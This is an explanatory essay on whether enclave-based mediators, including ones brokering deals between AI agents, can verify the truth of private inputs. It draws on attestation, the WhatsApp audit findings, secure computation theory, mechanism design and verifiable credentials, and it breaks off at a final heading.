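# Checking whether private inputs given to an enclave mediator are true

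## What an enclave proves about a private input

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Most mobile phones contain one, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and it guards data such as the face template that unlocks the device. Intel and AMD now sell server processors that protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends this protection to graphics processors that run AI models.

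Two parties who do not trust each other can load a program into an enclave and each send it secrets that the other never sees. The program is a mediator if it reads both sides' private inputs and then recommends or carries out an agreement. A mediator lets a party use a secret in a negotiation without giving it away. Normally, the owner of a piece of information loses control of it by sharing it, which *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the copy problem. But a party can also misreport, meaning that it knowingly submits a false private input, and the other side cannot challenge an input it never sees.

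For example, two companies might each send an AI agent to a mediator in an enclave to arrange the sale of a trained model. The seller's agent claims that the seller's revenue last quarter was $2 million, that the model is 94% accurate on the buyer's task, that the seller will accept no less than a certain price, and that the seller has sold no other copy. A bank has a record of the revenue. Anyone with the model and suitable data can test the accuracy. Only the seller knows its lowest price. The claim about other copies is a negative claim, meaning a claim that something does not exist or was not done, and nobody keeps a record of sales that did not happen.

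### Hashes, signatures and attestation

An enclave's proof relies on two standard cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length (64 hexadecimal characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A person who has the hash of a program can therefore check that a copy is identical to the original. A hash doesn't show whether a file's contents are true, because an invented set of accounts can be hashed just as a real one can.

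A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if someone changed the message after it was signed or signed it with a different key. It doesn't test whether the message is true, so a false message can carry a valid signature. To find out whose public key it is, a reader relies on a certificate, which is a statement that the key belongs to a particular person or device, signed by someone the reader already trusts.

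*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how chip makers put these parts together. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. A cloud operator who inspects the memory finds only encrypted data, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the pattern of memory accesses stays visible.

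During start-up, each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, is hashed before it takes control. The result is the measurement, the hash of the loaded program. An attestation is a statement of that measurement, signed by a key in the hardware. Each party can tell which program the measurement refers to if the mediator's source code is public and compiles to an identical file for everybody (a reproducible build), because the party can then compile the code it has read and compare hashes. Otherwise, a party learns only that the enclave runs some fixed program.

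The seller's agent can now send its claims in five steps.

1. The seller and the buyer each read the mediator's source code, compile it and note the measurement they expect.
2. One of them starts the enclave. The mediator generates a fresh key pair, and the private key never leaves the encrypted memory.
3. The seller's agent sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and requests an attestation. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and the mediator's public key.
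4. The agent checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature, the nonce and the measurement.
5. If everything matches, the agent encrypts its claims so that only the holder of the mediator's private key can decrypt them, and sends them off. The buyer's agent makes the same checks for itself.

Each item in the report prevents a particular attack. Without the measurement, the enclave could be running any program. Without the nonce, an attacker could present an old report. Without the mediator's public key, the operator could show a genuine attestation and then collect the secrets encrypted to its own key.

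Trask and his co-authors claim only that breaking the proof would require the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer to collude. A thief who obtains a chip's signing key, for instance by physically attacking the chip, can forge attestations for any program. Practice also falls short of the five steps. In the pilot that Trask and his co-authors describe, Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights it keeps secret, inside an enclave on secret test prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, with the evaluation institute AVERI on the other side. The team could not replace all of Google's proprietary code with open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran, and it accepted the arrangement knowing this. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical file, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore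 still had to trust Google a fair amount about what program was running.

### Data that the measurement does not cover

A measurement covers only what was hashed at launch. Data that enters later can still change what a program does, and auditors found a serious case of this at WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) announced a service that would process users' messages with AI without anyone, including Meta, being able to access them. Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025, before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones.

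One of the eight concerned environment variables, which are named settings that an operating system passes to a program at start-up. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that the system read these settings from configuration files after the chip had taken the measurement. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes the operating system load a chosen file into a program when it starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have pointed it to hostile code that copied every message to a secret server. The attestation would have passed every check, because the measured files were unchanged.

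Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these variables and tests explicitly for dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly resolved four, and left eight of low or informational severity unresolved. One fix added a missing nonce. Without it, an attacker who had broken into a single enclave once could have replayed its attestation indefinitely from a fake server.

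Trail of Bits concludes that developers must either include a piece of data in the measured start-up or treat it as potentially hostile. A private input to a mediator has to be treated as potentially hostile, because it arrives after launch and differs from one negotiation to the next. This precaution achieves less with a private input than it did with the environment variables, where Meta could list the harmless characters in advance. A mediator can reject a revenue figure that is negative or not a number, but it would accept both $1 million and $2 million, and nothing inside the enclave shows which one is the seller's real revenue. Adding a hash of the input to the attestation would not help, because the hash would show which bytes the mediator received, not whether the figure is true.

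### Secrecy, program, origin and truth

Calling an exchange through an enclave "verified" can mean that it has any of four properties, which are described below for the revenue claim.

| Property | What it means for the revenue claim | Does the enclave supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The input stays secret | Neither the buyer nor the cloud operator sees the figure | Yes |
| The agreed program ran | The mediator that both sides had read processed the figure | Yes |
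| The input has a known origin | The figure came from the bank, and nobody changed it on the way | No |
| The input is true | The seller's revenue last quarter was $2 million | No |

Both "yes" entries need a qualification. Secrecy covers only what the mediator does not release, and the buyer may be able to infer something about the seller's figures from the terms of the agreement. The agreed program may also be bad. Gloria Z stresses that an attestation identifies the code but does not show whether the code does what its users want.

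An input can be true without proof of its origin, which engineers call provenance, and proof of origin doesn't make an input true. The seller can type in the right figure from memory, with nothing to show where it came from. A bank can also correctly report that $2 million reached the seller's account when the money was a loan from a parent company rather than income.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the use of enclaves for AI agents and identifies nine security goals for these systems. The truth of what an agent is told is not among them. The goals include input confidentiality, execution integrity (the intended code ran), and message authenticity and provenance. A system needs means beyond the enclave to provide authenticity and provenance, and the survey treats provenance across several agents as conditional.

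### The same gap without hardware

Trask and his co-authors illustrate joint computation with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that compares two numbers. Both check the attestation and then upload their balances, and the program outputs which of them is richer and deletes everything else. No step in the procedure checks the balances, so a millionaire with 3 million can enter 30 million.

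Pure cryptography has the same limitation, so the enclave hardware is not the cause. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs by exchanging messages, with no enclave or trusted third party. They define security by comparison with an ideal model, in which an incorruptible outsider privately collects everyone's inputs, computes the function and returns the results. A protocol is secure if a cheater can achieve nothing in the real exchange that he could not also achieve in the ideal model.

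Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, describes what a dishonest party can do in the ideal model for two parties. Let x be the seller's real input, y the buyer's, and f the agreed function. An honest seller sends x, and the outsider computes f(x, y). A dishonest seller may send any other input x′ of the same length, and the outsider then computes f(x′, y), correctly and in confidence. Goldreich lists three things that no protocol can prevent: a party can refuse to take part, substitute its input, or break off early. He adds that "there is no way to talk of the correct input" to a protocol, so a seller who sends x′ has not broken the protocol.

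*Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2009) begins with a stronger ideal, in which the trusted party obtains each participant's correct input. The paper then adopts the weaker model because some attacks are impossible to avoid. A footnote again uses the example of a bank balance, about which an unscrupulous user may lie.

*Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) lists "correctness" among the properties of a secure protocol, meaning that each party receives the right output for the inputs the parties supplied, whether or not those inputs are true. In an auction, correctness guarantees that the highest bid wins and that the auctioneer cannot change this, but not that a bid reflects what the bidder thinks the goods are worth. The ideal model does restrict liars in one way, which Lindell and Pinkas call independence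 of inputs. A cheater has to choose a false input without knowing the honest party's input. The seller's agent can exaggerate, but it cannot first look up how much the buyer would pay and tailor the exaggeration to that amount.

An enclave is meant to serve as an incorruptible third party, implemented in hardware. Even an enclave with no flaws in its chip or code would only be equivalent to the trusted party of the ideal model. The seller could still send it a false input x′, so better hardware will not solve this problem.

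Goldreich notes one exception in a footnote. Where the other parties can verify an input, as with certified inputs, the ideal model can limit a party to joining with its correct input or staying out. Whether this exception applies depends on what "verify" can mean for a given claim.

### What input verification verifies

Trask and his co-authors (2020) call this part of the problem input verification, the ability to verify that the information one receives comes from entities one trusts. It is one of five components they identify in the control of information flows. In their example of a letter, the envelope keeps the contents private, and the signature provides input verification by showing that the signer approved the text. They write that newer techniques can also establish specific attributes of an input, such as that it came from a trusted source or that an event fell within a certain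 range of dates.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to AI governance and illustrates it with a driver's licence. A barman checking a customer's age must look at the whole card, because a date of birth cut out of it would prove nothing. With signatures and zero-knowledge proofs (which prove a statement about hidden data without disclosing the data), the customer could show that she is over the age limit without revealing her birthday or address.

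Both versions of the definition concern whether an input comes from a trusted source. The barman learns what the licensing office recorded, so the proof still succeeds if the office wrote down the wrong year. People accept most facts on the word of a source they have reason to trust, so this is not a defect in the technique. But it does mean that confidence in the claim depends on confidence in the source, and that input verification requires a source other than the claimant.

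### The checks open to the seller's four claims

The bank is such a source for the revenue figure. It has its own record and no stake in the sale, so the mediator can in principle check where the figure comes from. But the bank's record can be accurate even when the claim is false, as with the loan that looks like income.

The accuracy claim needs no outside source, because the mediator can run a test. The 94% figure would then be a result the agreed program computed rather than an input, and the attestation covers what that program does. The buyer still has to ask whether the test used the right model and data, but need not rely on the seller for the score.

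The seller's lowest acceptable price allows neither kind of check, because it is an intention. Even if the mediator could read the seller's written instructions to their agent, a seller who expects this can write a higher number. The only remaining option is to look for terms of agreement that satisfy an incentive constraint, the condition that a party does at least as well by reporting the truth as by any misreport.

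A seller's claim that it has sold no other copy of a model is much harder to confirm than to refute. One receipt from another customer would refute it, but copying a file leaves no mark on the original, and the mediator has access only to what the parties bring into the enclave. Other people may report a sale they know about, and the seller can put down a deposit that it forfeits if a second copy turns up. These measures can make lying riskier or less likely, but they don't give the buyer proof.

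## Mediated agreements when lying costs nothing

A seller who enters a false figure into an enclave faces no penalty if nobody can ever check it. Whether the seller lies then depends on how the mediator uses the figure. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in the field of mechanism design, usually assuming a mediator whom everyone trusts. Their results show which agreements an enclave can support when it cannot verify its inputs.

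### Incentive constraints

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, analyzes the sale of a single object. It is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each party knows its own value and considers the other's two possible values equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and recommends a sale at the midpoint if the buyer reports a higher value than the seller. If both are honest, they trade in three cases out of four.

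Under the midpoint rule, a seller who values the object at $0 earns more by lying, even when the buyer is honest. An honest report brings a price of $10 from a $20 buyer and $50 from a $100 buyer, or $30 on average. A claim of $80 loses the sale to the $20 buyer but raises the $100 buyer's price to $90, which makes $45 on average. The rule therefore violates the seller's incentive constraint.

Myerson repairs the rule by making exaggeration risky. Call a trader eager if it would accept many prices (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100) and reluctant otherwise. Two eager traders still trade at $50. An eager and a reluctant trader now trade only with probability q, at a price that leaves the eager one a profit of y. The incentive constraint for an eager seller is

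½·q·y + ½·50 ≥ ½·q·(100 − y)

with the average profit from honesty on the left and the average profit from claiming $80 on the right. A reluctant trader joins only if y is at most 20. The largest q that meets both conditions is 5/6, with y = 20, and an eager seller then expects $33.33 whether it lies or not. The mediator has to cancel one in six of the sales between an eager and a reluctant trader, although such a sale would create a gain.

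Securing honest reports costs the traders fairly little in this example. If both always told the truth, the midpoint rule would give them joint gains of $35 on average, compared with $33.33 under Myerson's plan. But when nothing deters lying, the midpoint rule has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims $80 and the buyer reports honestly, and the joint gains drop to $30.

A more elaborate procedure, such as one with several rounds of offers, would not help. According to the revelation principle, any outcome that rational parties reach in equilibrium under any procedure, even by lying, can also be reached by a plan under which they report honestly to a mediator. The mediator asks each party for the truth, works out the lie that party would have told, and proceeds as if it had received the lie. In the equilibrium where the seller always claims $80, the equivalent honest mediator ignores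 the seller's report and offers the object to the buyer for $90. To prove that no procedure can achieve an agreement, it is therefore enough to show that no honest plan can.

Many mediators can only recommend, and a party may ignore the recommendation. *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) defines a communication equilibrium as one in which no player expects to gain by manipulating either reports or actions. *Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) credits the concept to Myerson and Françoise Forges. It requires that each party, whatever its private information, do at least as well by being honest and obedient as by making any false report, departing from the recommendation in any way, or both. This rules out gains from a double deviation, in which a party lies, learns something from the recommendation, and then disobeys. *Sequential Equilibria in Games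 with Communication* describes communication equilibrium as the limit of what players can achieve by communicating. An enclave that carries out the agreement itself, for instance by releasing a file against payment, reduces the opportunities for disobedience but not for misreporting.

The enclave's secrecy matters for honesty as well as for confidentiality. Myerson notes that his plan works only if the two traders report separately. An eager seller who knew that the buyer had reported $100 could claim $80 and expect $66.67 instead of $50.

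The parties also have to agree on a program, and one of them may already have private information when it proposes the code. The proposal can reveal something about the proposer, and the proposer will not accept less than it could get without mediation. Koessler and Skreta prove that the outcomes possible under these conditions are the communication equilibria that give every type of proposer at least its payoff in some equilibrium without communication, given some belief of the others about the proposer. The plan that would be best on average before anybody had private information can fail to meet this requirement.

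### An invention that the buyer's agent can inspect

An inventor has to show an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that two AI agents bargain over the invention inside an enclave, which either releases the invention and the payment together or deletes everything. Their example is John Harrison, the English clockmaker who waited forty years for his reward after he showed officials his marine chronometer. With an enclave, Harrison's agent could have disclosed the design to the king's agent without the risk of going unpaid.

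In the model, the invention is worth w to the buyer, and w is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows w. A seller who keeps the invention gets a·w from it, where a is a fraction that both sides know. A sale therefore creates a gain of (1 − a)·w. Without an enclave, the seller discloses nothing for fear of theft, and the gain is lost.

Inside the enclave, the two agents split the gain equally, which is the standard Nash bargaining solution. The seller receives what it could get alone plus half of the gain, so the price is (1 + a)/2·w and the buyer keeps (1 − a)/2·w. For example, if a is 0.8 and w is 0.5, the seller could get 0.4 alone, the price is 0.45, and the buyer's profit is 0.05.

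The main theorem of Stephenson and colleagues is that the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price, which leaves both sides better off than without the enclave. The theorem assumes that the agents faithfully pursue their owners' interests and that the invention is worth no more than the enclave can protect. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several enclave providers. The limit on the invention's value then depends on how many providers would have to collude, how likely they are to get caught and how large the penalty is.

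A seller can also disclose only part of the invention, worth v. It then receives (1 + a)/2·v for that part and keeps a·(w − v) from the rest. Each additional unit of disclosed value earns the seller (1 + a)/2 instead of a, so the seller discloses everything it has.

This argument depends on the model's restriction that v may be smaller than w but never larger. Economists call information partially verifiable if a party can tell some lies about it but not others, and *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types* is part of the literature on mediators who face such parties. The restriction is reasonable for a chronometer. Harrison could have left out a component, but he could not have made the drawings describe a more accurate clock than the one he had designed. The king's agent would have judged the accuracy from the design itself, without needing Harrison's opinion. Stephenson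 and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the agents must be able to assess the invention's performance well enough.

They also explain why the buyer's agent should see the whole invention and not just proofs of selected properties. A buyer looking for a forklift might receive proof that an object can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, buy it, and discover that it is an elephant. Both proven properties are true, but the buyer did not think to ask whether the object needs food and water.

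Stephenson and colleagues allow for an agent that misreports the value of the invention, but they treat this as a random error, like a mistake in the payment. A cap on the buyer's budget limits the losses from such mistakes. In one of their examples, the buyer expects a profit until payment errors reach 0.6 with the cap, or 0.4 without it. Random errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, whereas a seller who lies to get a better price will always overstate the value.

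### The same sale on the seller's word alone

Now suppose the buyer's agent sees only a number the seller typed in, like the revenue figure in the sale of the trained model. The price still rises with the disclosed value, but the seller can now claim more than w. The incentive that led to full disclosure now leads every seller to claim a value of 1. With a = 0.8, the buyer would pay 0.9 for an invention worth 0.5 on average, so the buyer's agent would refuse.

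The mediator could instead cancel some sales, which deterred exaggeration in Myerson's plan and might do so here. Stephenson and colleagues do not examine this case. The calculation below examines it in their model, using an argument in the tradition of George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market and William Samuelson's 1984 work on bargaining when one side knows more.

1. Let the mediator sell the invention with probability q(w) after a report of w, and let the buyer pay the seller t(w) on average. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider rules under which the seller reports honestly.
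2. Write U(w) = t(w) − a·w·q(w) for an honest seller's average gain compared with keeping the invention. Now take a second seller, whose invention is worth slightly more, w + d. If the owner of the better invention reported w, it would gain U(w) − a·d·q(w). If the owner of the worse invention reported w + d, it would gain U(w + d) + a·d·q(w + d). Neither lie may pay, so U(w) exceeds U(w + d) by an amount between a·d·q(w + d) and a·d·q(w).
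3. As d shrinks, U falls at the rate a·q(w). Adding up these changes from w to 1 gives U(w) = U(1) + a·∫q(s)ds, with the integral running from w to 1. Sellers of poor inventions must therefore receive larger gains, because they could pose as sellers of good ones and would give up less in the sale.
4. Averaged over all sellers, this gain is U(1) + a·∫w·q(w)dw, with the integral now running from 0 to 1.
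5. The sale creates a total average gain of (1 − a)·∫w·q(w)dw. The buyer gets what remains after the seller's share:

Buyer's expected profit = (1 − 2a)·∫w·q(w)dw − U(1)

U(1), the gain of the seller with the best invention, cannot be negative, since this seller would otherwise stay away. The integral is positive whenever the mediator arranges any trade. If a is greater than ½, the buyer therefore loses money on average under every rule that leads to trade. In that case no mediator can support a sale, whatever program it runs and however secure its enclave is.

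If a is at most ½, every invention sells at any single fixed price between a and ½, because even the best one is worth only a to its owner and the average one is worth ½ to the buyer. This price doesn't depend on the seller's report, so the parties could trade without the mediator.

With a = 0.8, truthful disclosure would produce an average gain of 0.1 for the two sides to share. Without it, the gain falls to zero, because at any price up to 0.8 the buyer receives, on average, only 62.5% of what it pays. At a price of 0.4, for example, only sellers whose inventions are worth less than 0.5 want to sell, so the buyer gets an average value of 0.25. Lowering the price to 0.2 drives away the half of these sellers with the more valuable inventions and reduces the average value to 0.125.

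The result holds only if the payment cannot depend on a value the parties observe later. A royalty or a forfeitable deposit would make lying costly for the seller. The calculation also assumes that nobody outside the sale subsidises it, that both parties care only about average profit, and that the buyer has no other evidence about w.

Lying destroyed the whole gain in this sale but less than 5% of it under Myerson's plan, because the two sellers lie about different things. Myerson's seller misstates its own value for the object, so the buyer may pay a worse price but still knows what it is buying. The inventor misstates what the buyer will receive. In the sale of the trained model, the seller's lowest acceptable price is like the claim made by Myerson's seller, so a mediator can use it without checking it, though some sales will be lost. The revenue figure is like the inventor's claim if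 the buyer can learn from it what the model will earn. In that case, an unchecked figure is useless to a mediator when the seller could earn more than half as much with the model as the buyer could.

### Honest reports in a dispute

In a dispute, each side is tempted to exaggerate its strength. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies how much conflict a mediator can prevent without checking what either side says. Two parties contest a pie, which shrinks if they fight. Each party is either strong or weak and knows only its own type. After a fight, equally matched parties split what is left, while a strong party takes the larger share against a weak one. The paper is mainly about wars, but economists explain costly trials and strikes in a similar way.

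Suppose two parties are dividing a pie of 100, and a fight would destroy 30 of it. Half of all parties are strong, and a strong party wins all of the remaining 70 from a weak one. A strong party expects 70 from fighting a weak opponent and 35 from fighting a strong one, for an average of 52.5. It will reject an equal split, which gives it only 50, unless it learns something about its opponent.

Hörner and colleagues calculate the program that leads to the least conflict. Their formulas use two ratios. The first, λ, is the odds that a party is strong, here 1. The second, γ, is what a strong party gains by fighting a weak opponent instead of accepting 50, divided by what it loses by fighting a strong one. Here γ is 20/15, or 4/3. When λ lies between γ/2 and γ, as it does here, the mediator should recommend an equal split

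- to two strong parties with probability (2λ − γ)/(λ·(γ + 1 − λ)) = 1/2,
- to a strong and a weak party with probability (2λ − γ)/(γ·(γ + 1 − λ)) = 3/8.

This gives the following program.

| Reports to the mediator | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70 for the strong party and 30 for the weak with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each |
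| Both strong | Recommends 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise breaks off, and the parties fight |

A weak party gains nothing by lying to this mediator. If it is honest, it gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, which makes 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it gets an average of 62.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half the time and loses everything the other half, an average of 25, which again makes 43.75 overall.

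The threat of breaking off mediation keeps weak parties honest. If the mediator always recommended 50 each when both parties claimed to be strong, a weak party could raise its average to 56.25 by lying, so every party would claim to be strong. The mediator therefore sometimes has to break off even when both parties have told the truth and would prefer 50 each to the 35 each gets from fighting. Two strong parties meet in a quarter of all disputes, and the mediator breaks off half of those, so one dispute in eight ends in a fight.

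The mediator must also sometimes hide from a strong party that its opponent is weak. A strong party that knew this would refuse 50, because it could win 70 by fighting. Recommending 70 whenever a strong party faces a weak one would avoid that refusal but make it more attractive to falsely claim strength. The mediator therefore recommends 50 in some of these cases too. A strong party that receives this recommendation knows only that its opponent is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. Fighting would bring it 3/7·70 + 4/7·35 = 50 on average, the same as the recommendation, so it has no reason to refuse.

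When parties announce their strength directly to each other, each learns exactly what the other announced. A strong party then insists on 70 from every weak opponent. To keep weak parties honest despite this, talks between two strong parties must fail four times out of five. In the best honest equilibrium of direct talks, one dispute in five ends in a fight, compared with one in eight under the mediator.

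Hörner and colleagues also compare the mediator with an arbitrator who can force a settlement on the parties. In this example, the arbitrator would give a strong party 62.5 against a weak one, which the strong party would refuse if it could. The mediator instead recommends 70 in some cases and 50 in others. Both sides accept these terms voluntarily, and the average and the frequency of conflict are the same as under arbitration. In this model, an enclave that only recommended the settlement would therefore do as well as one that executed it.

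A mediator does not always do better than direct talks. If only a third of the parties are strong, the best program contains no blurring, and in theory direct talks do just as well. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay, who studied a similar model, found no advantage for a mediator that meets the parties separately. In that model, a party's secret is its own cost of fighting, whereas here its strength also affects what the opponent would get from a fight.

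A mediator must also break off talks when the rules require it. A human mediator who wants peace will be tempted to keep trying, and Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may be no better than direct talks. An enclave could help, since the parties can confirm by attestation that the program will break off as agreed. But they could start another mediator after the first quits, and if they expect to do this, breaking off no longer deters a weak party from lying. Koessler and Skreta explicitly assume that the players cannot communicate outside the chosen device, which an enclave does not guarantee.

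### A computer mediator in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this program with a computer as the mediator. They ran 12 sessions with 12 participants each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, who earned $28 on average. Participants divided a pie of 100, which shrank to 70 if they fought. A strong player who fought a weak one took all 70. Half of the players were strong in six sessions, and a third were strong in the other six.

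In each round, the computer paired the participants at random and told each of them privately whether they were strong or weak. They could then claim to be strong, claim to be weak or stay silent. In 20 rounds of direct talks, they sent this message to their opponent and then made demands. In another 20 rounds, they sent it confidentially to the computer, whose program was displayed on a screen at the front of the room throughout. In 30 other rounds, participants took turns as the mediator and could make any recommendation the computer could make or refuse to mediate. The researchers varied the order of the treatments between sessions.

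| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who reported honestly (half strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players who reported honestly (a third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Disputes settled peacefully (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Disputes settled peacefully (a third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Confidential reporting to the computer roughly doubled the honesty of weak players, as the theory predicts, but the rates of peaceful settlement did not differ significantly from those of direct talks. In theory, the computer's program could have settled 87.5% of disputes when half of the players were strong and 77.8% when a third were, but the actual rates were far lower. Human mediators did worst, although Casella and colleagues paid them more for refusing to mediate than for making a recommendation that a player then rejected.

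Lying by weak players explains some of the extra conflict. When a weak player claimed to be strong, the computer was more likely to receive two reports of strength and end the mediation. More surprisingly, when half of the players were strong, honest strong players rejected more than a third of the equal splits the computer recommended to them.

These rejections are rational if players expect others to lie. If every report is true, the program leaves a strong player exactly indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting. But if only 60% of weak players report honestly and the rest claim to be strong, a strong player who is recommended 50 has a 46% chance of facing a weak opponent, instead of 43%, and would get 51.1 on average by fighting. Casella and colleagues prove that whenever the best program uses blurring, any lying makes it optimal for an honest strong player to refuse every equal split.

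Even truthful reports would not guarantee the intended result. Casella and colleagues found a second equilibrium of the same program in which everyone reports truthfully but strong players refuse every equal split because they expect other strong players to refuse too. Given the program's probabilities, the chance of peace would then fall from 87.5% to about 56%.

A program without blurring would be less fragile. Casella and colleagues calculate that when half of the players are strong, such a program could settle 80% of disputes, and a few lies would not cause strong players to start rejecting its recommendations. They did not test it, but the sessions in which a third of the players were strong suggest that removing the blurring would not be enough. The computer's program used no blurring in those sessions, and the peace rate was still only 46%. Many strong players claimed to be weak and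 then rejected the computer's recommendation. They expected the same payoff from this as from honesty and obedience, but it caused fights that an honest report would have avoided.

In both versions of the game, the theoretically best program leaves some players indifferent between the conduct it depends on and conduct that leads to conflict. Myerson's plan for the sale has the same weakness, since his eager seller expects $33.33 whether he lies or not. A designer could make honesty strictly better, but only by cancelling more sales or breaking off more often. Mediators may still help in simpler settings. Casella and colleagues know of one other laboratory test of a mediation program, in which Blume and co-authors gave private information to only one side. In that test, mediation led to more honest reports and moderately higher payoffs.

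AI agents might calculate their best moves more accurately than students do, but this could lead to less peace. When half of the players were strong, strong players accepted nearly 60% of the equal splits, whereas the theory predicts that they would accept none, given how many others were lying. Agents who lied as often as the students but then responded optimally would therefore have reached peace less often.

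## Signed documents and signed measurements

A bank that signs its customers' statements can confirm the seller's revenue without taking part in the sale. The seller sends the mediator the signed statement instead of typing in a number, and the signature shows that the figure came from the bank.

*Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three roles in such an exchange. The issuer (here, the bank) creates the signed document, the holder (the seller) keeps it and passes it on, and the verifier (the mediator) checks it. The document's subject, the person or company it describes, need not be the holder.

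### How the mediator checks a bank statement

1. The bank writes a statement with the seller's name and public key, the payments received during the quarter, the date of issue and a serial number. It signs all of this with its private key.
2. The seller stores the file, and its agent later sends it to the attested mediator in encrypted form. The bank doesn't have to know about the sale.
3. The mediator checks the signature with the bank's public key.
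4. It checks that this key belongs to a bank that both parties accept.
5. It compares the dates in the statement with today's date and with the quarter in the seller's claim.
6. It looks up whether the bank has revoked the statement or the key.
7. It sends the seller's agent a nonce, which the agent signs with the private key that matches the public key in the statement. The mediator now knows that the holder controls the subject's key.

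The signature check takes an ordinary processor well under a millisecond. The checks after it depend on information that the statement cannot supply.

Anyone can generate a key pair and claim to be a bank, so the mediator needs a list of acceptable issuers. If the list is part of the program, both parties have read it and the measurement covers it. If the mediator loads the list after launch, the cloud operator could add a key of its own, much as an insider at Meta could have injected malicious code into WhatsApp's system through unmeasured settings.

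An enclave also relies on the operator for its network connection and often for its clock. An operator who colludes with the seller could set the clock back to a date when an expired document was still valid. The mediator can guard against this by sending a nonce to an outside time service and accepting only a signed reply.

For revocation, Bernstein and colleagues describe a status list, a long string of bits, each giving the status of one document. The mediator downloads the whole list so the bank doesn't learn which customer is negotiating. The mediator must reject the statement if it can't get a signed, recent list. Otherwise, the operator could get a revoked statement accepted by blocking the download.

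### Verifiable credentials and the EU wallet in late 2026

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a common format for signed documents of this kind, called verifiable credentials. A credential typically names the issuer and the subject, states one or more claims about the subject, gives the date it becomes valid, and carries a signature or similar proof. Anyone can define new kinds of claims, so a bank could add one for quarterly revenue. By May 2025, W3C had adopted all but two of the specifications Bernstein and colleagues describe.

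A verifier can also check a credential against a template that lists the fields it should contain. This would catch a revenue field that contains text, but not one that contains the wrong number. A draft of W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

The European Union wants every resident to be able to carry signed credentials on their phone. According to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), an EU regulation requires each member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Certain private companies must accept the wallets a year later. Both people and businesses can hold a wallet, and use is voluntary.

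Most countries will miss the deadline. In October, according to El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026), only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch in time. Six other countries had a test version, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria said it would be late. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, had said practically no country would meet the deadline.

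The wallets that do launch will lack formal approval at first. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* found none listed as certified on the European Commission's website a few weeks before the deadline. Jon Ølnes of the identity company Signicat said that meeting all the certification requirements could take until late 2027. A company not registered in a member state cannot sign up to receive data from the wallets, even if it has customers in the EU. This would probably exclude a mediator run by an American company without a European subsidiary.

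In the sale of the trained model, the seller could use a wallet to show that it is a registered business. The wallet would not prove the revenue claim, because the documents planned for wallets are identity cards, licences and certificates rather than bank statements.

### Reading the whole document

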